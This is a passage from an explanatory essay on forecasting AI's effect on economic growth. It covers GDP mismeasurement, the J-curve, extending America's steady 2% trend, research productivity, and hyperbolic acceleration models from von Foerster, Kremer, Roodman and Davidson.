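Official figures can also be misleading about timing. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have argued that a major new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it, in a J-shaped curve, because firms have to build assets that statisticians do not count.

Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $10 million of services a year. For two years it has ten of them reorganise the business around a new technology, and annual sales fall to $9 million. Measured output per worker drops by 10%, but true output hasn't fallen, because the firm is also producing about $1 million a year of new procedures and skills. In the third year the ten workers return to their usual jobs, and the new procedures lift sales to $10.4 million. Measured productivity jumps by 16%, to 4% above its original level. Economists would count that 4% as TFP growth, because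 their capital figures don't include the procedures. Official figures therefore understate productivity during the investment and overstate it afterwards.

National accounts treat software and scientific research as investment. Groshen and colleagues note that the accounts leave out spending on a firm's organisation. Such spending may be much of what firms need to use AI well. Bresnahan and Gordon add that adapting to an invention can take far longer than making it, partly because adapting often depends on further inventions.

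However, the firm's accounts for the first two years would look the same if the reorganisation were a waste of money. Weak productivity growth therefore supports the J-curve only if there is separate evidence that firms are building something useful. The theory also predicts only a delay, so unmeasured investment can't explain an upswing that never comes.

### Where AI appears in the accounts

Korinek and colleagues assign no value to AI that people use at home, since most of this value lies outside GDP. Suppose a family pays an accountant $300 to prepare its tax return, then switches to a free chatbot and spends the $300 on restaurant meals. Its total spending is unchanged, but it now has both the tax return and the meals. Groshen and colleagues discuss an earlier case, in which search engines let people do the work of travel agents themselves. They think GDP is right to exclude such work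 because nobody earns an income from it. Since 2012, BEA has published a separate account of household production, such as cooking and gardening. A similar account could cover AI used at home.

When one firm sells AI services to another, GDP includes them only through what the buyer produces. Say a law firm earns $10 million a year reviewing contracts and starts paying $1 million a year for an AI system. The law firm's contribution to GDP falls to $9 million and the AI company contributes $1 million (ignoring its own purchases), so the total is still $10 million. GDP rises if the law firm reviews more contracts, or if the staff it no longer needs find productive work elsewhere.

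Suppose the law firm now halves its fee and reviews twice as many contracts. Its revenue stays the same, but its real output doubles. Real GDP will show the doubling only if the price index reflects the lower fee. If BLS treats the AI-assisted review as a new service and attributes the lower fee to lower quality, the index will not fall and real output will seem unchanged. This could be the most serious problem for measuring AI, because it affects paid work, which clearly belongs in GDP.

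Data centres create the opposite risk, since spending on them can lead people to overestimate AI's contribution to GDP. BEA counts equipment as investment wherever it was made, then subtracts imports to calculate GDP. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP by only $3 billion. The services that the servers later provide count towards GDP if someone pays for them.

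GDP can also miss American work on goods made abroad. Groshen and colleagues describe a smartphone that an American firm designs and an Asian firm makes. BEA may record the phone's full wholesale value as an import without recording the design as an export, which understates American output. The same could happen with AI chips.

### Could official figures miss a transformation?

Moll and Imas say that GDP may not fully reflect the welfare gains from AI. Medicine is probably the best example. Health care made up 17.5% of American GDP in 2014, compared with 0.1% for phones, and statisticians find its quality very hard to measure. When new antidepressants reduced the need for expensive therapy, ordinary price indexes did not count the cheaper treatment as a fall in price. BLS and BEA have experimental indexes that price the treatment of a disease as a whole, but even these leave out the value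 of longer lives. If AI led to a cheap cure for a disease that now takes years of expensive treatment, spending on that disease would collapse and measured output could fall.

But statisticians can miss only so much growth. The next table shows what share of true output they would have to miss if official growth stayed at 2% while true growth was higher.

| True growth per year | Missing after 1 year | Missing after 3 years | Missing after 5 years |
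|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| 10% | 7% | 20% | 31% |
| 30% | 22% | 52% | 70% |

Real GDP can miss the value of free services such as Facebook, which was worth about half a percent of GDP to its users in 2017. An AI boom that doubled true growth to 4% could perhaps stay hidden for a few years if most of the gains came from free services and better quality. For 30% growth to stay hidden, statisticians would have to be missing over half of the economy's output within three years, even though firms were selling it and paying people to make it. Explosive growth would therefore show up in GDP, even with today's imperfect methods. This is partly true by definition, because explosive growth means growth in measured output.

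Something important need not show up in GDP. A medical breakthrough might matter more to people than several points of growth. GDP can also grow slowly during rapid progress in AI without any measurement error. In the software and haircut economy, growth slowed to 3% a decade even though every price and quantity was measured correctly.

### What mismeasurement does to the 2% trend

A constant error in official growth figures would leave the trend just as steady. If the figures had always understated growth by 0.4 percentage points a year, the true rate would be 2.4% instead of 2%, and output per person would have risen about 35-fold in 150 years instead of 20-fold. True growth could have risen from 2.4% to 3.4% while the official rate stayed the same only if the error had grown from 0.4 to 1.4 points a year.

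The error in measured real GDP growth has probably changed somewhat over time. Cars, radio, television, plastics and antibiotics spread through the American economy between about 1920 and 1965. If statisticians missed more of the value of new goods in those years than in others, true growth was less steady than measured growth. Statistical methods have also changed. In 1996, the Boskin Commission estimated that the consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. A later study put the error at 0.87 points for 2001, partly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had adopted better methods. Improvements like these lower measured inflation, which raises measured real growth even when nothing in the economy has changed.

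Groshen and colleagues found that the total error was stable between 2000 and 2015, and concluded that it could not explain the slowdown in productivity growth during those years. Their evidence for stability is limited because, for consumer goods, they assumed a fixed error for each product and varied only its share of spending.

Adding the value of free services only to recent GDP figures would make growth appear to accelerate because the method changed, much as joining historians' estimates to official accounts does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can add Facebook from 2004 onwards, but they have no comparable estimates for the arrival of radio or television. Comparing AI with the 2% trend therefore requires using the same measure throughout. Moll and Imas do this in their bet that American real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033, so benefits that never enter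 GDP, however large, would not affect who wins.

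## Extending the steady growth of the past 150 years

The simplest forecast of American living standards assumes that they will keep growing at their past rate. Since 1870, real output per person in the United States has stayed close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means it has grown by a roughly constant percentage each year. A forecaster can extend that line without any view about AI.

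### The Dallas Fed's chart

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published the widely shared *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. They estimated that American GDP per person grew about 1.9% a year from 1870 to 2024 and drew four paths from there to 2050. In the first, AI keeps growth at its historical rate, as earlier technologies did. In the second, AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. The other two follow a "technological singularity", meaning that AI surpasses human intelligence, not that a curve becomes infinite. Either machines learn to produce everything and output per person rises steeply, or they kill everyone and output falls to zero.

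Wynne and Derr see little evidence for giving either extreme much weight and find the modest boost more reasonable. The 0.3 points are the low end of a range that Goldman Sachs economists estimated, with a median of 1.5 points and a high of 3.0. The table adds each of these figures to the 1.9% trend for ten years.

| Extra growth per year, for ten years | Output per person in 2050, relative to 2024 | Gap above the trend |
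|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 times | – |
| 0.3 points | 1.68 times | 3% |
| 1.5 points | 1.89 times | 16% |
| 3.0 points | 2.18 times | 34% |

Wynne and Derr say the modest boost would add only a few thousand dollars per person in 2050. With Goldman's median, the gain would be about five times as large. The chart is therefore reassuring in large part because it uses the lowest figure in the range.

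The historical trend is also less steady than it looks. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) reports that output per hour of work grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year since. Extending the earlier rate from 2007 would have overestimated today's output per hour by about 13%, a gap that takes up only about 4% of the height of a logarithmic chart covering an 18-fold rise. Yet the 0.7-point difference between the two rates is more than twice the modest AI boost. A ten-year forecast based on the long-run trend can therefore be off by more than the AI effect it is supposed to reveal.

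### Why past technologies did not bend the line

Charles Jones begins his argument for continuity by noting that electricity, engines and computers all spread without changing the long-run growth rate. In a passage that Conversable Economist quotes, he adds that many of these inventions automated part of the work of finding new ideas.

Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, attributes steady 2% growth to a series of big ideas. An economy with only the steam engine, or only electricity, would soon have run into diminishing returns. On this view, great inventions kept growth from slowing. AI may be the next of these ideas and keep the trend going for another 50 years, whereas growth would slow without it.

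Syverson (2026) interprets the same history more optimistically, noting that past general purpose technologies (those with uses across the whole economy) did speed up productivity growth. The two accounts are compatible if each acceleration was temporary. Wynne and Derr describe rapid productivity growth after the Second World War, two slow decades from the early 1970s, a boom from the mid-1990s partly due to computers, and slow growth again since the financial crisis. A straight line fitted to this history averages the fast and slow periods.

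If Jones is right, forecasters can easily count AI twice. Suppose growth would fade to 1% a year without a major new technology, and AI adds 1.5 percentage points. Growth will then be 2.5%, but a forecaster who assumes that 2% would have continued anyway and adds the same 1.5 points will predict 3.5%. Estimating what AI adds to growth therefore requires an estimate of growth without AI. The historical trend cannot provide one because it includes the effects of every earlier technology.

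In the San Francisco talk, Jones calls a continuation of the 2% trend the worst case for growth. He says his career has biased him towards the pessimistic view, but he expects AI to change things profoundly over the next 25 years. In the 2026 paper, he describes an acceleration as "distinctly possible". Earlier machines replaced people in only some tasks, whereas AI combined with robots might eventually perform all of them.

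### More research for the same growth

Evidence that growth needs a constant supply of new effort comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Research effort is the number of researchers that research spending could hire at the wage of a highly educated worker. Research productivity is the percentage growth that each of them produces. If it were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep the economy growing at a fixed rate forever, and doubling their number would double the rate.

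The best-known test is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose 18-fold while the doubling time stayed roughly the same, so each researcher contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. If research productivity had stayed constant, the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

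The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted. Effort rose 8-fold under the narrowest definition of the industry's research and 26-fold under the broadest. Even the 8-fold increase is large, given that the rate of progress did not change.

"Harder to find" refers to percentage growth. With a doubling every two years, a chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so a doubling in 2014 also added about three million times as many. There were 18 times as many researchers, so each one accounted for about 160,000 times as many added transistors. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title, and that is the right question for a forecaster who wants to extend a constant percentage growth rate.

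The same pattern appears in most of the other areas studied. The years of life saved per published cancer trial fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and so did cotton research on one of two measures.

For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so research effort would have had to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, but it doubled only about every 16. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell by nearly half over the period, so even the research-driven part of growth was not constant.

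These economy-wide figures are less reliable than those for chips. The spending data include software, books and films but exclude research abroad, and TFP can change for reasons unrelated to research. Some of the extra researchers may also have duplicated each other's work, which would mean that effective effort grew more slowly than spending. Bloom and colleagues reply that research productivity would still be falling even if research effort had grown half as fast.

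### Gains that cannot repeat

The American population grew a little more than twofold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so roughly a tenfold increase in research effort must have come from devoting a larger share of resources to research. A country can raise the share of its workers in research from 1% to 10%, but another tenfold increase would require every worker to do research.

Rising education also increased growth temporarily. For most of the twentieth century, each generation of Americans spent longer in school than the one before. Suppose average schooling rises by one year per decade, and each extra year makes a worker 7% more productive. Output per worker then grows about 0.7 percentage points a year faster. Schooling can't keep rising at this rate indefinitely, because it would eventually take up people's working years. Once it stops rising, workers keep their higher productivity,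 but the extra growth disappears.

After these gains run out, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Jones argues that income per person depends on the total number of ideas, because any number of people can use an idea at once, and that the number of ideas depends on how many people look for them. Long-run growth in living standards therefore depends on population growth, which is slowing and could turn negative.

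Bloom and colleagues write the relationship as

long-run growth of A = growth of research effort / β

where A is TFP and β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. They estimate a β of 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. With the larger figure, TFP growth of 1.5% a year takes growth in research effort of 5.1% a year. Research effort that grew by only 0.5% a year, in line with a slowly growing population, would support TFP growth of just 0.15%.

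The decline would be slow, because research gets harder only as technology advances. The same equation implies that if growth in research effort fell overnight from its past 4.3% to 0.5%, TFP growth would drop from 1.3% to 0.7% after 25 years and to 0.5% after 50. Output per person would grow somewhat faster than TFP, since firms install more capital as technology improves. American firms also use ideas from abroad, so more research in other countries could delay the slowdown. The 2% trend has thus depended on rising research effort, helped by rising education, to roughly offset falling research productivity.

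AI could do the work of the missing researchers. Jones reports that an early OpenAI reasoning model took five minutes to solve a problem from his own work that had taken him a couple of hours. If AI adds just enough research effort to make up for slower population growth, the 2% trend continues. If it adds much more, growth rises above the trend. The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is therefore compatible with either outcome.

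### Why 2% growth must eventually end

Even with plenty of research, growth at 2% a year cannot go on indefinitely. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), the philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky calculated that 8,200 more years of it would make the world economy 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Nobody could travel beyond our galaxy in that time without going far faster than light, and the galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

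Some readers objected that value can grow without using more material, since people can invent better things to do with the same atoms. In reply, Karnofsky's *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* imagined a second of bliss worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, then a whole year of such seconds, and then a person living that year for every atom in the galaxy. Growth at 2% would pass this total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) The example shows how strange the world would have to become for the trend to continue, though he says he never meant it to prove that such growth is impossible.

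Growth at 2% until 2100 would use up less than 1% of the 8,200 years, so the limit gives no reason to expect a change this century. It also gives no reason to expect faster growth rather than slower growth. Karnofsky lists three ways the trend could end: stagnation, an explosion of growth, or the collapse of civilisation. Faster growth would bring the limit closer, since an economy growing at 30% a year would reach the same size in about 620 years.

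The arithmetic is a reason not to treat 2% growth as the natural state of an economy, with only departures from it needing explanation. A trend that must eventually end also needs an explanation for continuing. Karnofsky thinks it is at least as reasonable to extend the much longer history of accelerating growth. The case for doing so depends on the evidence for that history, because the limit implied by the number of atoms in the galaxy doesn't favor either trend.

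### A trend forecast made in 1970

The strongest argument for extending the straight line is its past accuracy. A forecaster in 1970 who extended 2% growth for fifty years would have expected American output per person to reach 2.7 times its 1970 level by 2020. On the chart Jones uses, actual output stayed close to that path. If growth had averaged 1.8%, the forecast would have been only 10% too high.

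The same forecast would have contained nothing about personal computers, the internet or smartphones. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, so computing power doubled slightly more often than every two years. Conversable Economist asks whether anyone who had known this in 1970 would still have predicted 2% growth. Many would probably have predicted far more, and knowing about the technology would have made their forecasts worse. Economists usually attribute the modest effect on growth to weak links, the essential tasks that computers did not improve.

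The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil tried to forecast economic growth from technological progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* quotes his January 2001 claim that the economy "wants" to grow faster than 3.5% a year. American output per person grew by only 0.9% a year between 2000 and 2016. The population grew by less than 1% a year, so total output grew by less than 2% a year.

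But a forecaster in 1970 also had to choose which trend to extend. World output per person had grown by 3.1% a year during the 1960s. Extending that rate to 2020 gives a 4.6-fold rise, while the actual growth rates since 1970 imply a rise of about 2.5-fold. The long American average worked much better, but that would have been harder to see in 1970, after twenty years of rapid postwar growth.

Extending the trend from an earlier date gives a worse forecast. From 1820 to 1870, American output per person grew by about 1.2% a year. A forecaster who extended that rate from 1870 would have predicted a 5.7-fold rise by 2016. The actual rise was nearly 16-fold if growth averaged the 1.9% a year that Wynne and Derr report, or nearly 12-fold at the 1.7% that Bolt and van Zanden's figures imply. The 1870 forecast failed because the growth rate was still rising, whereas by 1970 it had settled near its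 new level. Computers were the main new technology of the later period, and they left most work to people. The success of the 1970 forecast is therefore good evidence about technologies that automate some tasks, but only weak evidence about AI that could automate nearly all of them.

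## Extending the acceleration of the past ten thousand years

A forecaster who distrusts the steady American trend can extend the much longer record, in which the growth rate has risen. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published the best-known attempt in *Science* in 1960. Under their formula, world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

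### Von Foerster's doomsday formula

The three fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In 1960 there were 66.87 years left until November 13, 2026. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.79 billion. Because the exponent is almost 1, halving the time left roughly doubles the population, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that population should therefore have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

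Nobody was meant to take the exact day seriously. The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and the day was von Foerster's birthday, according to *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The table compares the formula with Kremer's population figures up to 1990 and United Nations estimates after that.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
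|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% above |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 70% below |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. In 1987 Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. It fell below the prediction at about that time.

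The growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. Under the formula, annual population growth should have risen from 1.6% in the 1960s to 2.4% in the 1980s, but it fell from 2.0% to 1.8%. Population stayed above the forecast only because it had grown unusually fast in the 1950s and 1960s. Anyone who checked the forecast against population size rather than the growth rate would have kept trusting it for well over a decade after the pattern broke.

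The formula failed because people had fewer children. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for this choice. His criticism is a little harsh, since the forecast applied only if past growth continued, and the 1960 paper itself proposed halving the birth rate to stop that growth.

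The paper's argument for its own reliability has held up less well. The paper calculated that Charlemagne, using the population evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It put its own margin of error at about 10 years. But the forecasts converged because each forecaster had less time left to extrapolate over, and this gave no assurance that the pattern would hold for the remaining years.

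### Why the curve reaches infinity

Von Foerster's formula is a solution of the hyperbolic growth equation. If the exponent c in that equation is written as 1 + b, it becomes

dY/dt = g Y^(1+b)

and the percentage growth rate is g Y^b. To solve it, collect the Y terms on one side and integrate from a starting size Y0 at time zero:

Y^(−b) = Y0^(−b) − b g t

If b is positive, the left side gets smaller as the economy grows. The right side falls in a straight line and must reach zero, at which point Y is infinite. This happens at time

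T = Y0^(−b) / (b g) = 1 / (b × starting growth rate)

If b is negative, the right side rises forever, so the economy keeps growing at an ever lower percentage rate and never reaches infinity. Any positive b produces a singularity, though it can be far away. With 3% growth and a b of 0.1, it is 333 years away.

The solution is easier to use when written in terms of the time left:

Y = C / (T − t)^(1/b)

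growth rate = 1 / (b × (T − t))

where C is a constant. In von Foerster's formula, 1/b is 0.99, so b is almost exactly 1 and the growth rate is proportional to population.

### Fitting the curve by hand

The curve has three unknowns (C, T and b), so three data points are enough to determine it. In Roodman's series, GWP is $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. GWP rose 463-fold from 10,000 BCE to 1820 and 99-fold from 1820 to 2019.

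For any guess at T, each pair of points gives a value of 1/b, which is the logarithm of the factor by which output rose divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the time left before T shrank. If T is 2047, for example, the time left falls from 227 years in 1820 to 28 years in 2019. The right T is the one that gives the same 1/b for both pairs.

| Guess for T | 1/b from 10,000 BCE to 1820 | 1/b from 1820 to 2019 |
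|---|---|---|
| 2047 | 1.55 | 2.20 |
| 2035 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| 2029 | 1.51 | 1.51 |

The curve through all three points has a b of 0.66 and a singularity in 2029. It is already wrong, because its growth rate in 2019, ten years before the singularity, is 1.51 / 10, or 15%, whereas the world economy was growing at about 3%. The curve also puts GWP in 2026 at six times its 2019 level.

A forecaster could instead drop the 1820 point and require the curve to have 3% growth in 2019. This gives a b of 0.48 and moves the singularity to 2088, but it puts output in 1820 at $4.4 trillion, six times the estimate. No curve of this form passes through all three points and has 3% growth in 2019. Output grew very fast between 1820 and 2019 by earlier standards, but by the end of that period its growth rate was low for an economy of this size.

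### Kremer's two tests

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives a reason for the good fit, which makes it more persuasive. Like Jones, Kremer assumes that more people find more ideas. For most of history, better technology in turn meant more food and therefore more people. If both are true, the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Annual population growth was below 0.001% before 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Across 37 periods, the estimate of b is 1.03, close to the 1 that the theory predicts, or 1.22 if the data stop in 1960. Population size also predicted growth in three other historians' series, although the strength of the effect varied by more than half between them.

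The relationship is clearer in some eras than in others. In regressions that gave long and short periods equal weight, it lost statistical significance when the Roman Empire declined, after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and between 1600 and 1650. Giving long periods more weight, which Kremer considers more appropriate, restores significance in these periods. Kremer also responds to the concern that the early figures partly reflect their compilers' assumptions. He argues that if McEvedy and Jones filled gaps by assuming constant exponential growth, this would have hidden an acceleration rather than created one. His argument doesn't address other errors, such as a population figure for 5000 BCE that is eight times too low.

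The other test compares places instead of dates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. The table shows Kremer's figures for about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

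| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in the same order by technology as by land area would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

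This comparison is suggestive, but the sample is very small. Tasmania may have been more densely populated than mainland Australia, which Kremer attributes to Australia's deserts. Larger landmasses also have more species that people can domesticate, so land area could have raised both population and technology even if the number of inventors had no effect. Still, the comparison doesn't depend on population estimates for 5000 BCE, and the pattern would be a strange coincidence if population size had no effect at all.

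Neither test shows that the mechanism still operates. For today's population of eight billion, Kremer's full-sample equation gives population growth of 4.2% a year, but the actual rate is about 1%. Kremer expected such a slowdown, and in an extended version of the model, population growth falls once incomes are high enough. The data already showed growth levelling off after 1960. Kremer argued that rising incomes caused this, whereas war, epidemics or tyranny had caused earlier dips.

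### Roodman's model of a random history

Since population no longer follows the curve, a forecaster might look at output, which has kept growing faster than population. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) is the most thorough attempt to do this. Roodman preferred gross world product (GWP) to population because it seemed a better measure of the capacity to innovate. The main series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman considered earlier figures too conjectural, and doubted that growth worked the same way before language evolved.

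Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated any departure from it as noise. But a plague or a war also changes what comes afterwards. If growth depends on the size of the economy, an economy that loses a third of its output will grow more slowly for generations, and one that invents the wheel a thousand years early will stay ahead. Roodman therefore put the randomness into the growth process itself:

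change in Y = (s Y^(1+B) + δ Y) × time step + random shock

The first term represents hyperbolic growth, with s and B in place of g and b. The second allows for steady depreciation, and the shocks get larger as the economy grows. The method also works with unevenly spaced data, which matters because the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two are only nine years apart. Roodman also hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable.

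The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time GWP rises about 3.5-fold. To check the method, Roodman generated 10,000 artificial histories with a known B and tried to recover it from each. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the method Kremer used.

Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE vary enormously. In a sample of twenty, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by 5000 CE. The median explosion date is 1527. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This is a good fit, but the simulations use parameters estimated from the same data.

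When the simulations start from actual GWP in 2019, the median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10^69, so adding randomness did not remove the infinity. These numbers are much more precise than anyone's knowledge of the future because they assume that the equation itself is correct and will stay correct, although they do allow for random shocks and for error in the estimated parameters.

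### Predicting later periods from earlier ones

In a harder test, Roodman fitted the model only to GWP up to 1700, simulated the next 120 years and compared the results with the actual figure for 1820. He then repeated this for other dates between 1600 and 2019. If the model were right, the 14 actual values would be scattered evenly across the range of simulated ones, with no runs of high or low results.

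GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the early Industrial Revolution. All four values since 1990 were at low percentiles. The model thus predicted too little growth in the nineteenth century and too much in recent decades.

The 1820 result alone is not overwhelming evidence against the model, since one value in ten should fall in the top or bottom 5%. The runs are stronger evidence, because a single equation in which size alone determines the growth rate cannot represent a century of rapid change followed by decades of steadiness. Roodman suggests that a model with several interacting variables might reproduce the runs better.

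### Explosion as a sign of instability

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047. Innovations take time to spread, which rules out infinite output but would still allow it to become enormous. More generally, Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

The evidence for this comes from a second model, without random shocks, in which output is invested in population, capital, skills and technology, which all raise output. In two simulations, population starts at 1, and the other three inputs start at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy stagnates for a long time and then explodes around 1800. The second, which starts with only 0.3% less of those three inputs, declines in a poverty trap. Under the assumptions Roodman considers plausible, constant growth almost never occurs in such a model unless the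 modeller assumes it.

When Roodman added natural resources to the model and let economic activity use them up faster than sunlight renewed them, output shot up and then collapsed as resources ran out. The simulated people could not change their behaviour, so Roodman treats the result as a sign of direction rather than a prediction of ruin. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible cause if growth does explode. But small changes in the model's assumptions can produce either a boom or a collapse, so the model supports a wider range of forecasts and gives little reason to favour any particular date.

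### Growth below the curve

Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, studied the model while preparing a report on explosive growth. The model implied a 50% chance that GWP would be growing by 30% a year by 2043. Davidson concluded that this forecast was too aggressive, partly because the model overestimated growth in GWP over the previous 60 years and growth in output per person in the leading economies over the previous 120 years.

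The 1960s show how large such an error could be. GWP grew by 5.2% a year in that decade. With a b of 0.55, the predicted time until the singularity was 1 / (0.55 × 0.052), or 35 years, which put it around 2000. Growth then slowed, which pushed the predicted date later. Davidson observes that it has kept receding for decades.

The model also starts from the wrong growth rate. When fitted to data up to 2019, it gave a median prediction of 7% growth for 2020, because it derives growth from the size of the economy without separately considering recent growth. Actual world growth had averaged about 3.5% over the previous twenty years, and growth in the leading economies was nearer 2%. The growth rate must double 1.8 times to go from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%. In effect, the model starts the leading economies halfway between their present growth and something close to explosive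 growth. The half it skips is also the slower one, since each doubling of the growth rate takes less time than the one before.

Davidson adjusted the model to start with lower growth. The table compares the resulting median dates with those from the simple hyperbolic formula with b = 0.55. The dates in the last two columns are for growth of 30% a year.

| Growth assumed for 2020 | Simple formula | Davidson's median |
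|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 2105 | 2110 to 2140 |

Changing the starting growth rate to fit the recent record moves the predicted date of explosive growth from the 2040s to the 2070s or the next century. Davidson did not claim that the adjusted versions were better models, since recent growth might be unusually slow. But Roodman's range of 16 years either way includes none of this uncertainty about the starting rate.

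### Has the pattern ended?

The acceleration stopped about sixty years ago, which is the obvious objection to extending it. GWP in 2023 was roughly nine times its 1960 level. With a b of 0.55, the growth rate should have more than tripled, from about 5% to about 17%, but it fell to about 3%. Catch-up growth had raised the 1960s rate, but even a starting rate of 3% should have risen to 10%.

Roodman replies that history contains other slowdowns, and that bursts of innovation ended them. In Kremer's population table, world population did not grow between 200 and 400 or between 1200 and 1300, and it shrank in the fourteenth century, yet the long acceleration resumed each time. Sixty years is shorter than any of these periods. Roodman adds that economists have no equally simple theory of why growth in the leading economies has been so steady, so the steadiness could be temporary.

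The present slowdown differs from the earlier ones, which weakens this reply. Plague and conquest left the link between production and population growth intact, because survivors who produced more food could still raise more children. The demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as societies grew richer, broke that link. In Davidson's account, it had failed by about 1880 in the leading economies, where output per person has since risen while fertility has fallen. Growth in research effort can account for steady growth after that date, so there is less of a mystery than Roodman suggests. Extending the old curve through the present therefore assumes a link that no longer holds.

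The acceleration could resume if something restored the link between output and the number of minds at work. Davidson thinks advanced AI could do this. More output would pay for more computers, which would run more AI systems, whose ideas would raise output again. Human fertility would no longer limit the process. The failure of von Foerster's forecast does not refute this argument, because Davidson accepts that the old mechanism stopped and proposes a specific replacement.

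Roodman's model describes how growth behaves while the feedback operates, so it cannot predict when AI will restart that feedback. Davidson therefore gives the model little weight as evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Using the model's 2040s date to support early AI would be circular, because the date is calculated on the assumption that the feedback is working now.

We also cannot infer from history how strong the new feedback would be. Davidson points out that this depends on how easily people can make AI systems more capable, how many resources each system needs, how quickly research by AI runs into diminishing returns, and whether people are willing to hand over their work. These factors have little to do with the earlier feedback, in which better ploughs allowed medieval farmers to support larger families.

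The hyperbolic formula does show how strong the feedback would need to be. If growth starts at 3% and then accelerates smoothly, the time it takes to reach 30% is

(1/0.03 − 1/0.30) / b = 30 / b years

With Roodman's estimate of b, 0.55, this takes 55 years after the feedback restarts. With Kremer's highest weighted estimate for population, 1.22, it takes 25 years. Getting there in ten years would take a b of 3, far above either estimate, or a sudden jump in growth when AI first takes over a large share of work. Forecasts of explosive growth within a decade therefore require more than the feedback resuming at its historical strength.

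## Reading history as a few separate growth eras

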